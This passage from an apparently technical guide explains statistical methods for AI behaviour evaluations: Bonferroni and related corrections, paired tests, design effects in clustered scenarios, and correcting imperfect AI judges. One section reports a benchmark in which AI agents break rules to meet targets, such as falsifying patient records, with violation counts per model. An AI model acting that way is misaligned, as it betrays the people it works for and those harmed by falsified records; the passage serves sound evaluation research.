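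The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of intervals. For m conditions, the adjusted Jeffreys interval runs from the 0.025/m quantile to the 1 − 0.025/m quantile of the Beta(x + 1/2, n − x + 1/2) distribution. With 20 conditions, each interval contains 99.75% of the posterior probability for its condition.

| Condition | Ordinary 95% interval | Adjusted for 4 conditions | Adjusted for 20 conditions |
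|---|---|---|---|
| A (0 events) | 0% to 0.25% | 0% to 0.37% | 0% to 0.52% |
| B (3 events) | 0.08% to 0.80% | 0.05% to 0.98% | 0.03% to 1.18% |
| C (20 events) | 1.27% to 3.01% | 1.10% to 3.33% | 0.95% to 3.66% |
| D (500 events) | 46.9% to 53.1% | 46.1% to 53.9% | 45.2% to 54.8% |

The correction works even if the intervals are dependent, but it requires each interval to have its stated coverage, which Jeffreys intervals only approximate for rare behaviours. Adjusting Clopper–Pearson intervals in the same way gives guaranteed coverage.

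The number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of conditions, with 4 conditions making 6 pairs and 20 making 190. With 6 pairs, the Bonferroni threshold for each p-value is 0.0083. The p-value for the difference between B and C is still far below that, but if one condition has zero events, the other now needs 8 events instead of 6 for the difference to be significant.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulates four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Uncorrected tests of the six pairs found at least one false difference 19% of the time, and Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%. The uncorrected rate was lower than the 26.5% expected from six independent tests because the pairs share models, so their errors tend to occur together. The paper also compares six real models on 1,497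 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards.

More elaborate corrections gain little over Bonferroni. In the simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, with yes-or-no data and 1,000 items, Bonferroni produced at least one false difference 3.8% of the time and the Romano–Wolf procedure 4.9%. Romano–Wolf uses resampling to account for dependence between the tests. Arawjo recommends it for 30 or more items, unless any condition has fewer than five observations of its rarer outcome. That exception would rule it out for conditions A and B.

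The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among the differences an evaluator declares significant, rather than the chance of any false finding. Okamoto and colleagues used it within each family of related Fisher tests, along with Newcombe intervals for the differences. It suits studies that screen many conditions, when a few false leads are acceptable.

Leaving intervals uncorrected is also defensible if each is used to answer a separate question. A developer deciding whether to deploy the model with condition B's wording needs the interval for B, which shouldn't be wider because someone else tested 19 other wordings. But this argument fails if the evaluator singles out a condition because of its result. If 20 conditions all have a true rate of 1%, the one with the most events will typically have about 16 in 1,000 trials by chance, so a headline calling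 it "the most dangerous wording" would be wrong.

The report should state how many conditions were tested, show all of them, and label the intervals as uncorrected. *PRISM* (2026), a study of methods for changing how models use tools by altering their internal activations, does this well. It gives both ordinary 95% intervals and Bonferroni intervals for its 18 main comparisons, and labels the intervals for separate languages as individual and descriptive. After the correction, the interval for one apparent effect included zero.

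### Paired designs

The comparisons so far assume that the trials in one condition are independent of those in the other. This is right when each condition repeats a single fixed prompt, because the 17th run of A has no particular link to the 17th run of B. If an evaluator instead runs the same 1,000 prompts under both conditions, some prompts are harder than others in both, and comparing results prompt by prompt removes this shared variation.

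Suppose two system prompts again produce 500 and 550 events, now on the same 1,000 user messages:

| | Event under system prompt 2 | No event under system prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Event under system prompt 1 | 425 | 75 |
| No event under system prompt 1 | 125 | 375 |

The 800 messages with the same outcome under both reveal nothing about which system prompt is worse. The difference comes entirely from the other 200, called *discordant pairs*. With b = 75 and c = 125, the difference is (c − b)/n, or 5 points, and its standard error is

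$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}=1.41\text{ points}.$$

This gives an interval of about 2.2 to 7.8 points, compared with 0.6 to 9.4 for unpaired trials. If the outcomes under the two system prompts were unrelated, about 500 pairs would be discordant and pairing would not narrow the interval.

The matching test is McNemar's. If the system prompts are equally good, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), which tests whether models reject impossible engineering designs, gives the exact version:

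$$p=\min\{1,\;2\Pr[\text{Binom}(b+c,\tfrac12)\le\min(b,c)]\}.$$

For 75 and 125, p is about 0.0005. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gives 0.028.

For rare behaviours, pairing helps only if some of the same prompts produce the behaviour in both conditions. With 0 and 3 events, all three discordant pairs go the same way, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.25, as before. But if one condition has 10 events and the other has 20, on those same 10 prompts and 10 others, McNemar's p-value is 0.002, while Fisher's is about 0.10.

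Arawjo also compared interval methods for paired yes-or-no data, with 15 to 100 items per data set. The simulations deliberately included cases in which nearly all the discordant pairs differed in the same direction.

| Method | Average coverage, simulated data | Lowest coverage, simulated data | Interval score, simulated data | Interval score, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett–Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 0.278 | 0.351 |
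| May–Johnson, with a minimum width | 96.2% | 80.0% | 0.245 | 0.330 |
| Newcombe | 97.8% | 91.0% | 0.293 | 0.355 |
| Paired Bayesian | 97.4% | 89.0% | 0.290 | 0.352 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 0.387 | 0.421 |

The May–Johnson interval had the best scores, but Arawjo rejected it because its coverage fell to 80% in the worst case. He chose the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each of the two discordant counts and two to the number of pairs, then applies the Wald formula for paired data. Each worst-case coverage figure comes from only 300 data sets, so the difference between 91.7% and 91.0% means little. The bootstrap's failure is far too large to be due to chance. For p-values, he chose a mid-P version of McNemar's test, which had a false-positive rate of 1.9% on simulated data and detected more real differences than the exact version.

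These results don't transfer directly to 1,000 pairs, where the methods agree closely if there are plenty of discordant pairs in both directions. In the example above, the Bonett–Price interval is also 2.2 to 7.8 points. Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method is an exception. Arawjo found that it deteriorates beyond about 125 items, probably because it draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior and few of them fit a large data set, so another method is better for 1,000 pairs.

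In Mandujano Reyes's comparison of real models, pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, roughly what 50% more questions would have achieved. The gain is smaller when a model's outcome on a given prompt is largely random. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* retested two models and found that the overall rates stayed within the original Wilson intervals, but on one set of 18 items the verdicts matched the first run on only 11 for one model and 15 for the other.

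## When 1,000 runs are not 1,000 independent observations

Every interval so far assumes the binomial model, in which trials are independent and share one true rate. Whether 1,000 runs fit that model depends on how the evaluator chose the prompts and which rate the interval should describe. The same 1,000 results can estimate one rate about as precisely as 170 independent trials would, and another as precisely as 1,250 would.

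### One prompt, 1,000 prompts or 40 scenarios

In the invented example, each condition repeats one fixed message 1,000 times. If every run starts in a fresh session, the binomial model fits. But the *estimand*, the quantity the interval estimates, is only the rate on that one message. More runs can't show how the model would respond to a different message. Conditions C and D, for example, differ only in wording, but their observed rates are 2% and 50%.

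If an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts at random from a large collection and runs each one once, the number of runs that show the behaviour is binomial, even though the prompts have different true rates. The draws are independent, and each has the same probability of showing the behaviour, which is the average rate over the collection. The interval therefore describes the average rate on prompts of this kind. This holds only if the prompts are drawn at random, so it doesn't apply to a thousand paraphrases of 30 templates.

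Realistic scenarios take a lot of work to write, so many evaluations use a few of them and run each one many times. *PRISM* has 40 test scenarios, each in five languages with four runs per language, which makes 800 responses per condition. A similar design with 40 scenarios and 25 runs of each gives 1,000 trials.

| Design | Estimand | Plain binomial interval |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, 1,000 runs | Rate on that prompt | Right |
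| 1,000 random prompts, one run each | Average rate on all prompts of this kind | Right |
| 40 scenarios, 25 runs each | Average rate on those 40 scenarios | Too wide, often slightly |
| 40 scenarios, 25 runs each | Average rate on all scenarios of this kind | Too narrow, often badly |

The events and the trials must also be counted in the same unit. Kaur discusses a model card in which Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. The exact interval for 4 in 328 is 0.33% to 3.09%, but this is for the rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, and Anthropic sampled five for each prompt, 1,640 in all. The card doesn't give the number of bad responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response from it.

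### The design effect

Suppose there are N scenarios with m runs each, and scenario i has its own true rate pᵢ. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the variance of the overall observed rate when the scenarios are a random sample from a larger population:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\mu_w}{m}\right).$$

Here σ_b² is the variance of the true rates across scenarios, and μ_w is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the chance variation within a scenario. More runs per scenario shrink only the second term.

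The two components add up to p(1 − p), the variance of a single trial, where p is the average true rate. The share that comes from differences between scenarios is the *intraclass correlation*, ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + μ_w). It is 0 if all scenarios have the same true rate and 1 if the model always behaves the same way within a scenario. Substituting ρ and writing n for the total number of trials, N × m, gives

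$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. If the number of runs varies by scenario, the average is a reasonable substitute for m. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective number of trials.

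With 25 runs per scenario and a within-scenario correlation of ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8. The 1,000 trials therefore give about as much information as 172 independent ones, and at a rate of 50% the half-width of the 95% interval is 7.5 percentage points instead of 3.1. The plain binomial interval would contain the average rate for scenarios of this kind only about 58% of the time.

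Spreading the same 1,000 trials over more scenarios helps a great deal:

| Scenarios × runs | Effective trials, ρ = 0.2 | Half-width at 50%, ρ = 0.2 | Effective trials, ρ = 0.7 | Half-width at 50%, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 25 | 172 | 7.5 points | 56 | 13.1 points |
| 100 × 10 | 357 | 5.2 points | 137 | 8.4 points |
| 200 × 5 | 556 | 4.2 points | 263 | 6.0 points |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1,000 | 3.1 points |

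More runs of the same 40 scenarios soon add little information, because the effective number of trials can never exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With ρ = 0.2, that limit is 200. Five runs per scenario (200 in total) give 111 effective trials, and the next 800 runs add only 61.

An intraclass correlation of 0.2 may be too low. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found correlations from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited runs per problem would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model, compared with a single run per problem. These were coding tests at a fairly low sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), so other behaviours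 may have lower correlations.

Repetition can still make sense if a new scenario costs much more than a new run. Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number of runs per scenario is equivalent to

$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\times\frac{\text{cost of a scenario}}{\text{cost of a run}}}.$$

If ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario, is 0.2 and writing a scenario costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of runs per scenario is 20. Estimating ρ requires at least two runs per scenario, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs of each.

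### Effective counts in a Jeffreys interval

Survey statisticians have long computed intervals for small proportions from clustered samples. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, compared the Wald interval with seven alternatives in simulations. They found that the Wald interval, which the largest US household survey uses, fails for small proportions in these surveys too.

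A common repair is to put the effective number of trials into a better interval. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, the manual for a survey-analysis program, offers this for the Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Jeffreys intervals, among others. For the Jeffreys interval, keep the observed rate p̂, replace n with the effective number nₑ, and take the 2.5% and 97.5% points of

$$\text{Beta}\big(n_e\hat p+\tfrac12,\; n_e(1-\hat p)+\tfrac12\big).$$

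The effective counts are usually fractions, which a beta distribution can handle. If the counts in conditions A to D had come from 40 scenarios with 25 runs each and ρ = 0.2, the intervals would change as follows:

| Condition | Observed rate | Plain Jeffreys interval | With 172 effective trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0% | 0% to 0.25% | 0% to 1.4% |
| B | 0.3% | 0.08% to 0.80% | 0.02% to 2.1% |
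| C | 2.0% | 1.27% to 3.01% | 0.6% to 5.0% |
| D | 50.0% | 46.9% to 53.1% | 42.6% to 57.4% |

SAS also adjusts the effective sample size for the uncertainty in estimating the variance from a limited number of clusters. With 40 scenarios as the clusters, the adjustment lowers it from 172 to about 162.

For rare behaviours, how the events are spread across scenarios matters as much as their number. Suppose all 20 events in condition C came from a single scenario, in which the model broke its instruction in 20 of 25 runs. The estimated ρ is then 0.79 and the design effect is 20, so the data carry as much information as 1 event in 50 independent trials. The Jeffreys interval widens to 0.2% to 9.0% because the result depends on how common scenarios like that one are. If the 20 events had instead come from 20 different scenarios, there would be no sign of clustering and the plain interval would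 still apply. A table of event counts by scenario would let readers tell these cases apart.

When there are no events, ρ can't be estimated from the data, so the evaluator has to assume a value. Kaur also warns that using an effective number of trials in a binomial formula is only a rough approximation, and prefers a *beta-binomial* model, in which each scenario's true rate comes from a beta distribution. The upper limit depends heavily on which statistical model is used. For no events in 1,000 trials, the Clopper–Pearson limit is 0.37% if the trials are independent and 2.1% with 172 effective trials. A beta-binomial model with the same ρ of 0.2 gives 1.1%. In the worst case, the AI either always or never misbehaves in a given scenario, so there are only 40 independent observations and the limit is 8.8%.

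### A zero count over 40 scenarios

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) reports this limit. It tests whether AI agents break rules to reach a performance target, for example by falsifying patient records to fill a clinical trial. Each of its 40 scenarios has two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only gives it an incentive to. Each model ran once on each version, for 80 runs per model.

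Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in its 80 runs. If the runs were independent, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit would be 4.5%. But the two versions of each scenario share most of their content, so Li and colleagues counted 40 scenarios instead and reported an upper limit of 8.81%. This limit bounds a slightly different quantity, the probability that a new scenario of this kind would produce a violation in at least one version. Their *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole scenarios, gives an interval from 0% to 0% when there are no violations, as an ordinary bootstrap would.

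The cluster bootstrap is more informative for models with some violations. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 17 of 80 runs (21.2%). Li and colleagues give an interval of 10.0% to 33.8%, while a plain Jeffreys interval would be 13.4% to 31.1%. Their interval is about a third wider, which is close to the largest increase possible with two runs per scenario.

Both scenario-level results treat the 40 scenarios as a random sample from a larger set of similar stress tests, although the researchers wrote them. Li and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say that the benchmark doesn't estimate how often violations occur in real use. Adjusting for clustering can't correct for unrepresentative scenarios.

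### If only these scenarios matter

The opposite case arises when the evaluator wants the average rate on these 40 scenarios and no others. Repeating the evaluation would then mean running the same scenarios again, so differences between them are not a source of chance variation. The variance of the observed rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p\mid p_1,\ldots,p_N)=\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)\right]=\frac{1}{n}\left[\bar p(1-\bar p)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\bar p)^2\right],$$

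where p̄ is the average of the 40 true rates. The second equality follows from expanding the squares. The binomial formula uses p̄(1 − p̄)/n, which leaves out the subtracted term. That term can't be negative, so the binomial variance is never too small and is exactly right only if all scenarios have the same true rate.

If differences between scenarios account for 20% of the variance, the correct half-width at a rate of 50% is 2.8 percentage points, the same as for 1,250 independent trials, instead of 3.1. The plain interval is slightly too wide, but reporting it would do little harm.

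The gap grows in both directions as the differences get larger. In the coding study, Zhou and colleagues compared intervals computed from the pooled runs with intervals suited to each estimand. For the median model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model always succeeds on half of the problems and always fails on the rest. In the 40-scenario design, every repeat of the test would produce exactly 500 events. The rate on these scenarios would not vary by chance, but the confidence interval for the rate on new scenarios would have a half-width of 15.5 points.

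An evaluator can estimate the smaller variance from the observed rates in each scenario, but this has the same weakness as the Wald interval. The estimated variance is zero if every scenario has either no events or events in all 25 runs. Ye's method avoids this by testing each possible distribution of true rates with the variance it implies, much as the Wilson interval does for a single rate. Its intervals have at least the stated coverage for every possible set of true rates, whereas an ordinary bootstrap fell short in 41 of 135 simulated settings. However, on real data with up to 128 runs per problem, Ye's intervals were wider than those from a leading approximate method.

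Ye's method also covers other properties of the fixed set, such as the share of problems a model solves at least half the time. The data give only a lower limit on the share it can ever solve. They also give only a lower limit on the share of scenarios in which a model ever breaks a rule, since a scenario with no violations in 25 runs could still have a true violation rate of about 10%.

Ye recommends the fixed-set estimand for reporting results on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, and the broader estimand when the problems represent a population of tasks. A safety claim is usually about the population, because users won't restrict themselves to the test scenarios. The fixed-set estimand suits regression tests, in which a developer checks whether a new version of a model does worse on a fixed list of known failures.

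### Clustered standard errors and mixed models

Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which adjust for clustering without requiring a separate estimate of ρ:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2=\text{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s).$$

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s_{i,c} is the score of trial i in cluster c (1 for an event, otherwise 0), and s̄ is the overall rate. The sum runs over pairs of trials in the same cluster. If those trials tend to have the same outcome, most of the products are positive and the clustered standard error is larger than SE. When every scenario has the same number of runs, the result is almost the same as computing one rate per scenario and treating the 40 rates as the data.

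In Miller's real examples, clustering increased the standard error by widely varying amounts. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

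A clustered standard error is reliable only with enough clusters, and the usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors still has the faults of the Wald interval near 0% and 100%. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered evaluations in which each group of questions had its own true rate. In small data sets, neither the ordinary nor the clustered interval had the right coverage. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size.

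The Bayesian model had an advantage because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same model and priors that it used, which guarantees the right coverage on average. In additional simulations with other distributions of true rates, its coverage was still generally no worse than that of the methods based on the central limit theorem. For 40 scenarios and a rare behaviour, a beta-binomial model is probably the better choice, but the evaluator should check how much the upper limit depends on the prior for ρ.

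The choice of estimand is also central to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), a report on mixed models by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's summary, *New Report*. The same distinction applies to behaviour rates.

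In its simplest form, for a behaviour rate, a generalized linear mixed model is

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\alpha+b_i,\qquad b_i\sim N(0,\tau^2),$$

where α describes a typical scenario, bᵢ is the deviation of scenario i, and τ measures how much scenarios vary. The evaluator estimates α and τ from all the trials together, then averages the rate over the distribution of bᵢ. The gain in precision that NIST reported depends on extra assumptions, including the normal distribution of bᵢ.

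A mixed model also shows where the variation comes from. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. NIST found that on the penguin problems, scores varied more from question to question and answers to the same question were more consistent. The design effect would therefore be larger for the penguin problems, even though the average scores were about the same.

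Mixed models need enough events to estimate τ. Three events in 1,000 trials provide very little information about how much 40 scenarios vary, so the result would depend mostly on the assumed normal distribution. Showing the limits for several values of ρ is then better than showing a single pair that looks precise.

### Errors in scoring

Running more trials does not correct scoring errors. Suppose the true rate is 0.3% and an AI judge catches every event but wrongly flags 0.5% of the clean trials. The judge will flag about 0.8% of all trials on average. With 8 flagged trials in 1,000, the Jeffreys interval is 0.38% to 1.50%, which already excludes the true rate. With 800 in 100,000, the interval narrows around the wrong value, to 0.75% to 0.86%.

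An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. *Sensitivity*, s, is the share of real events the judge flags, and *specificity*, c, is the share of clean trials it correctly leaves alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the relationship between the reported rate r and the true rate p:

$$r=s\,p+(1-c)(1-p)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=\frac{r+c-1}{s+c-1}.$$

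This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. With a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.5%, it corrects a reported 0.8% to 0.3%.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate both error rates from a calibration set labelled by people. Suppose the judge flags 5 of 1,000 trials that people have found clean. The Jeffreys interval for its false-positive rate runs from 0.19% to 1.09%. The formula gives a corrected rate of about 0.6% at the lower limit and a negative rate at the upper limit. Scoring 100,000 trials with the judge would not reduce this uncertainty, so for rare behaviours the size of the calibration set can matter more than the number of trials.

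*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a classifier to find similar pairs of comments in paper reviews, faced the same limitation. The classifier's specificity was 96.8%, so the correction was valid only when the reported rate was at least 3.2%. Below that, the researchers set the corrected rate to zero. Their intervals do account for both clustering and calibration error. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled whole papers, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, and reapplied the correction.

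*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s + c − 1 is small, because the formula divides by it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to shorten the interval by choosing how to split the calibration set between positive and negative examples. Combining such an interval with a clustered design is harder. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (2022) handles weighted samples and imperfect tests together but leaves multistage cluster designs to future work.

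In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, a judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When a judge flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity. Without independent human labels, a judge's count of zero therefore sets no upper limit on the true rate.

Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't solve this either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by the same model gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because a judge that misclassifies an answer once will usually do so again. A panel of different models may do better. In Li and colleagues' study, at least three of four judges agreed on whether a run was a violation in 96.5%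 of cases. But judges can agree and be wrong, and a 3.5% rate of evenly split panels would still be a serious problem for a behaviour that occurs in 0.3% of runs.

Judge errors are especially likely to distort comparisons between conditions. A judge might wrongly flag 0.5% of replies under one wording and 1.5% under another, perhaps because the second produces longer replies. With 1,000 trials each and no real events, the expected counts are 5 and 15, for which Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.04. In his simulations for the toolkit evalstats, Arawjo found that uncorrected judges could produce many such false differences even when they agreed well with people. One judge of yes-or-no scores had a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.81, conventionally called "almost perfect". Comparisons using that judge still showed false differences about 37% of the time, against a nominal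 rate of 5%.

Arawjo recommends *prediction-powered inference*, which uses a random sample of human labels to estimate and remove the judge's bias. The corrected rate is

$$\hat p=\bar y_{\text{human}}+\lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}}-\bar f_{\text{human}}),$$

where ȳ_human is the rate according to people in the labelled sample, f̄_human is the judge's rate in the same sample, and f̄_all is its rate in the rest of the data. The weight λ is larger for a more accurate judge. Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels per condition.

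The gain may be smaller than evaluators hope. If people label 50 of 1,000 trials and the squared correlation between their labels and the judge's is 0.4, Arawjo's formula gives an effective sample of 50/(1 − 0.4 × 0.95), or about 81 human-labelled trials. At a true rate of 0.3%, a random sample of 50 will usually contain no events.

For rare behaviours, it is more useful for people to read every flagged trial and a random sample of the others. Reading the 8 flagged trials removes the false positives. If people then read 300 unflagged trials and find no missed events, then by the rule of three, up to about 1% of unflagged trials could still contain one. That is more than three times the true rate in the example, so an evaluator who needs a tight upper limit may have to read nearly all the unflagged trials.

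### Repeated answers, lost runs and model updates

The software that serves an AI model can violate the binomial model's assumptions. If a provider stores the first answer to a prompt and returns it whenever the prompt recurs, 1,000 runs of that prompt provide only one independent observation. Zhou and colleagues note that such caching or changes in the provider's service would violate their model, but they did not test directly for either. Evaluators can at least count the distinct outputs, since 1,000 identical long replies would be suspicious at any ordinary temperature.

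At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives near-identical replies. Li and colleagues used this setting to make their results easier to reproduce. It is reasonable if the deployed model will also use it, but repeated runs add almost no information, and finding no cases of a behaviour shows little about the same model at a higher temperature. Miller advises against lowering the temperature only to reduce chance variation, because this can increase the differences between questions. In his example, the true rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% at a temperature of 1. At zero, each rate moves to 0% or 100%, and the variance between questions triples.

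Discarded runs can matter more than the choice of interval. Li and colleagues excluded runs with environment errors, which left Llama 4 Maverick with 74 valid runs instead of 80. If 20 of the 1,000 runs in condition A had crashed and the other 980 had no events, the Jeffreys upper limit would hardly change, provided the crashes had nothing to do with the behaviour. But if every crashed run would have shown the behaviour, the rate would be 2%, about eight times that limit. A report can give both figures in one sentence. *PRISM* handles a related problem cautiously. When its judge could not label a response, it recorded the response as missing instead of counting it as safe.

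A model update partway through a test is harder to see in the results. If the true rate is 0% for the first 500 trials and 4% for the rest, the expected count is 20 events in 1,000, the same as in condition C. A count of 20 gives a Jeffreys interval of 1.27% to 3.01%, and intervals calculated this way will usually contain the average rate of 2%, for the same reason as with a fixed set of scenarios. But neither version of the model has that rate, and current users have the one that fails 4% of the time. An evaluator who records the model version and time of every run can check for this by comparing the early trials with the late ones.
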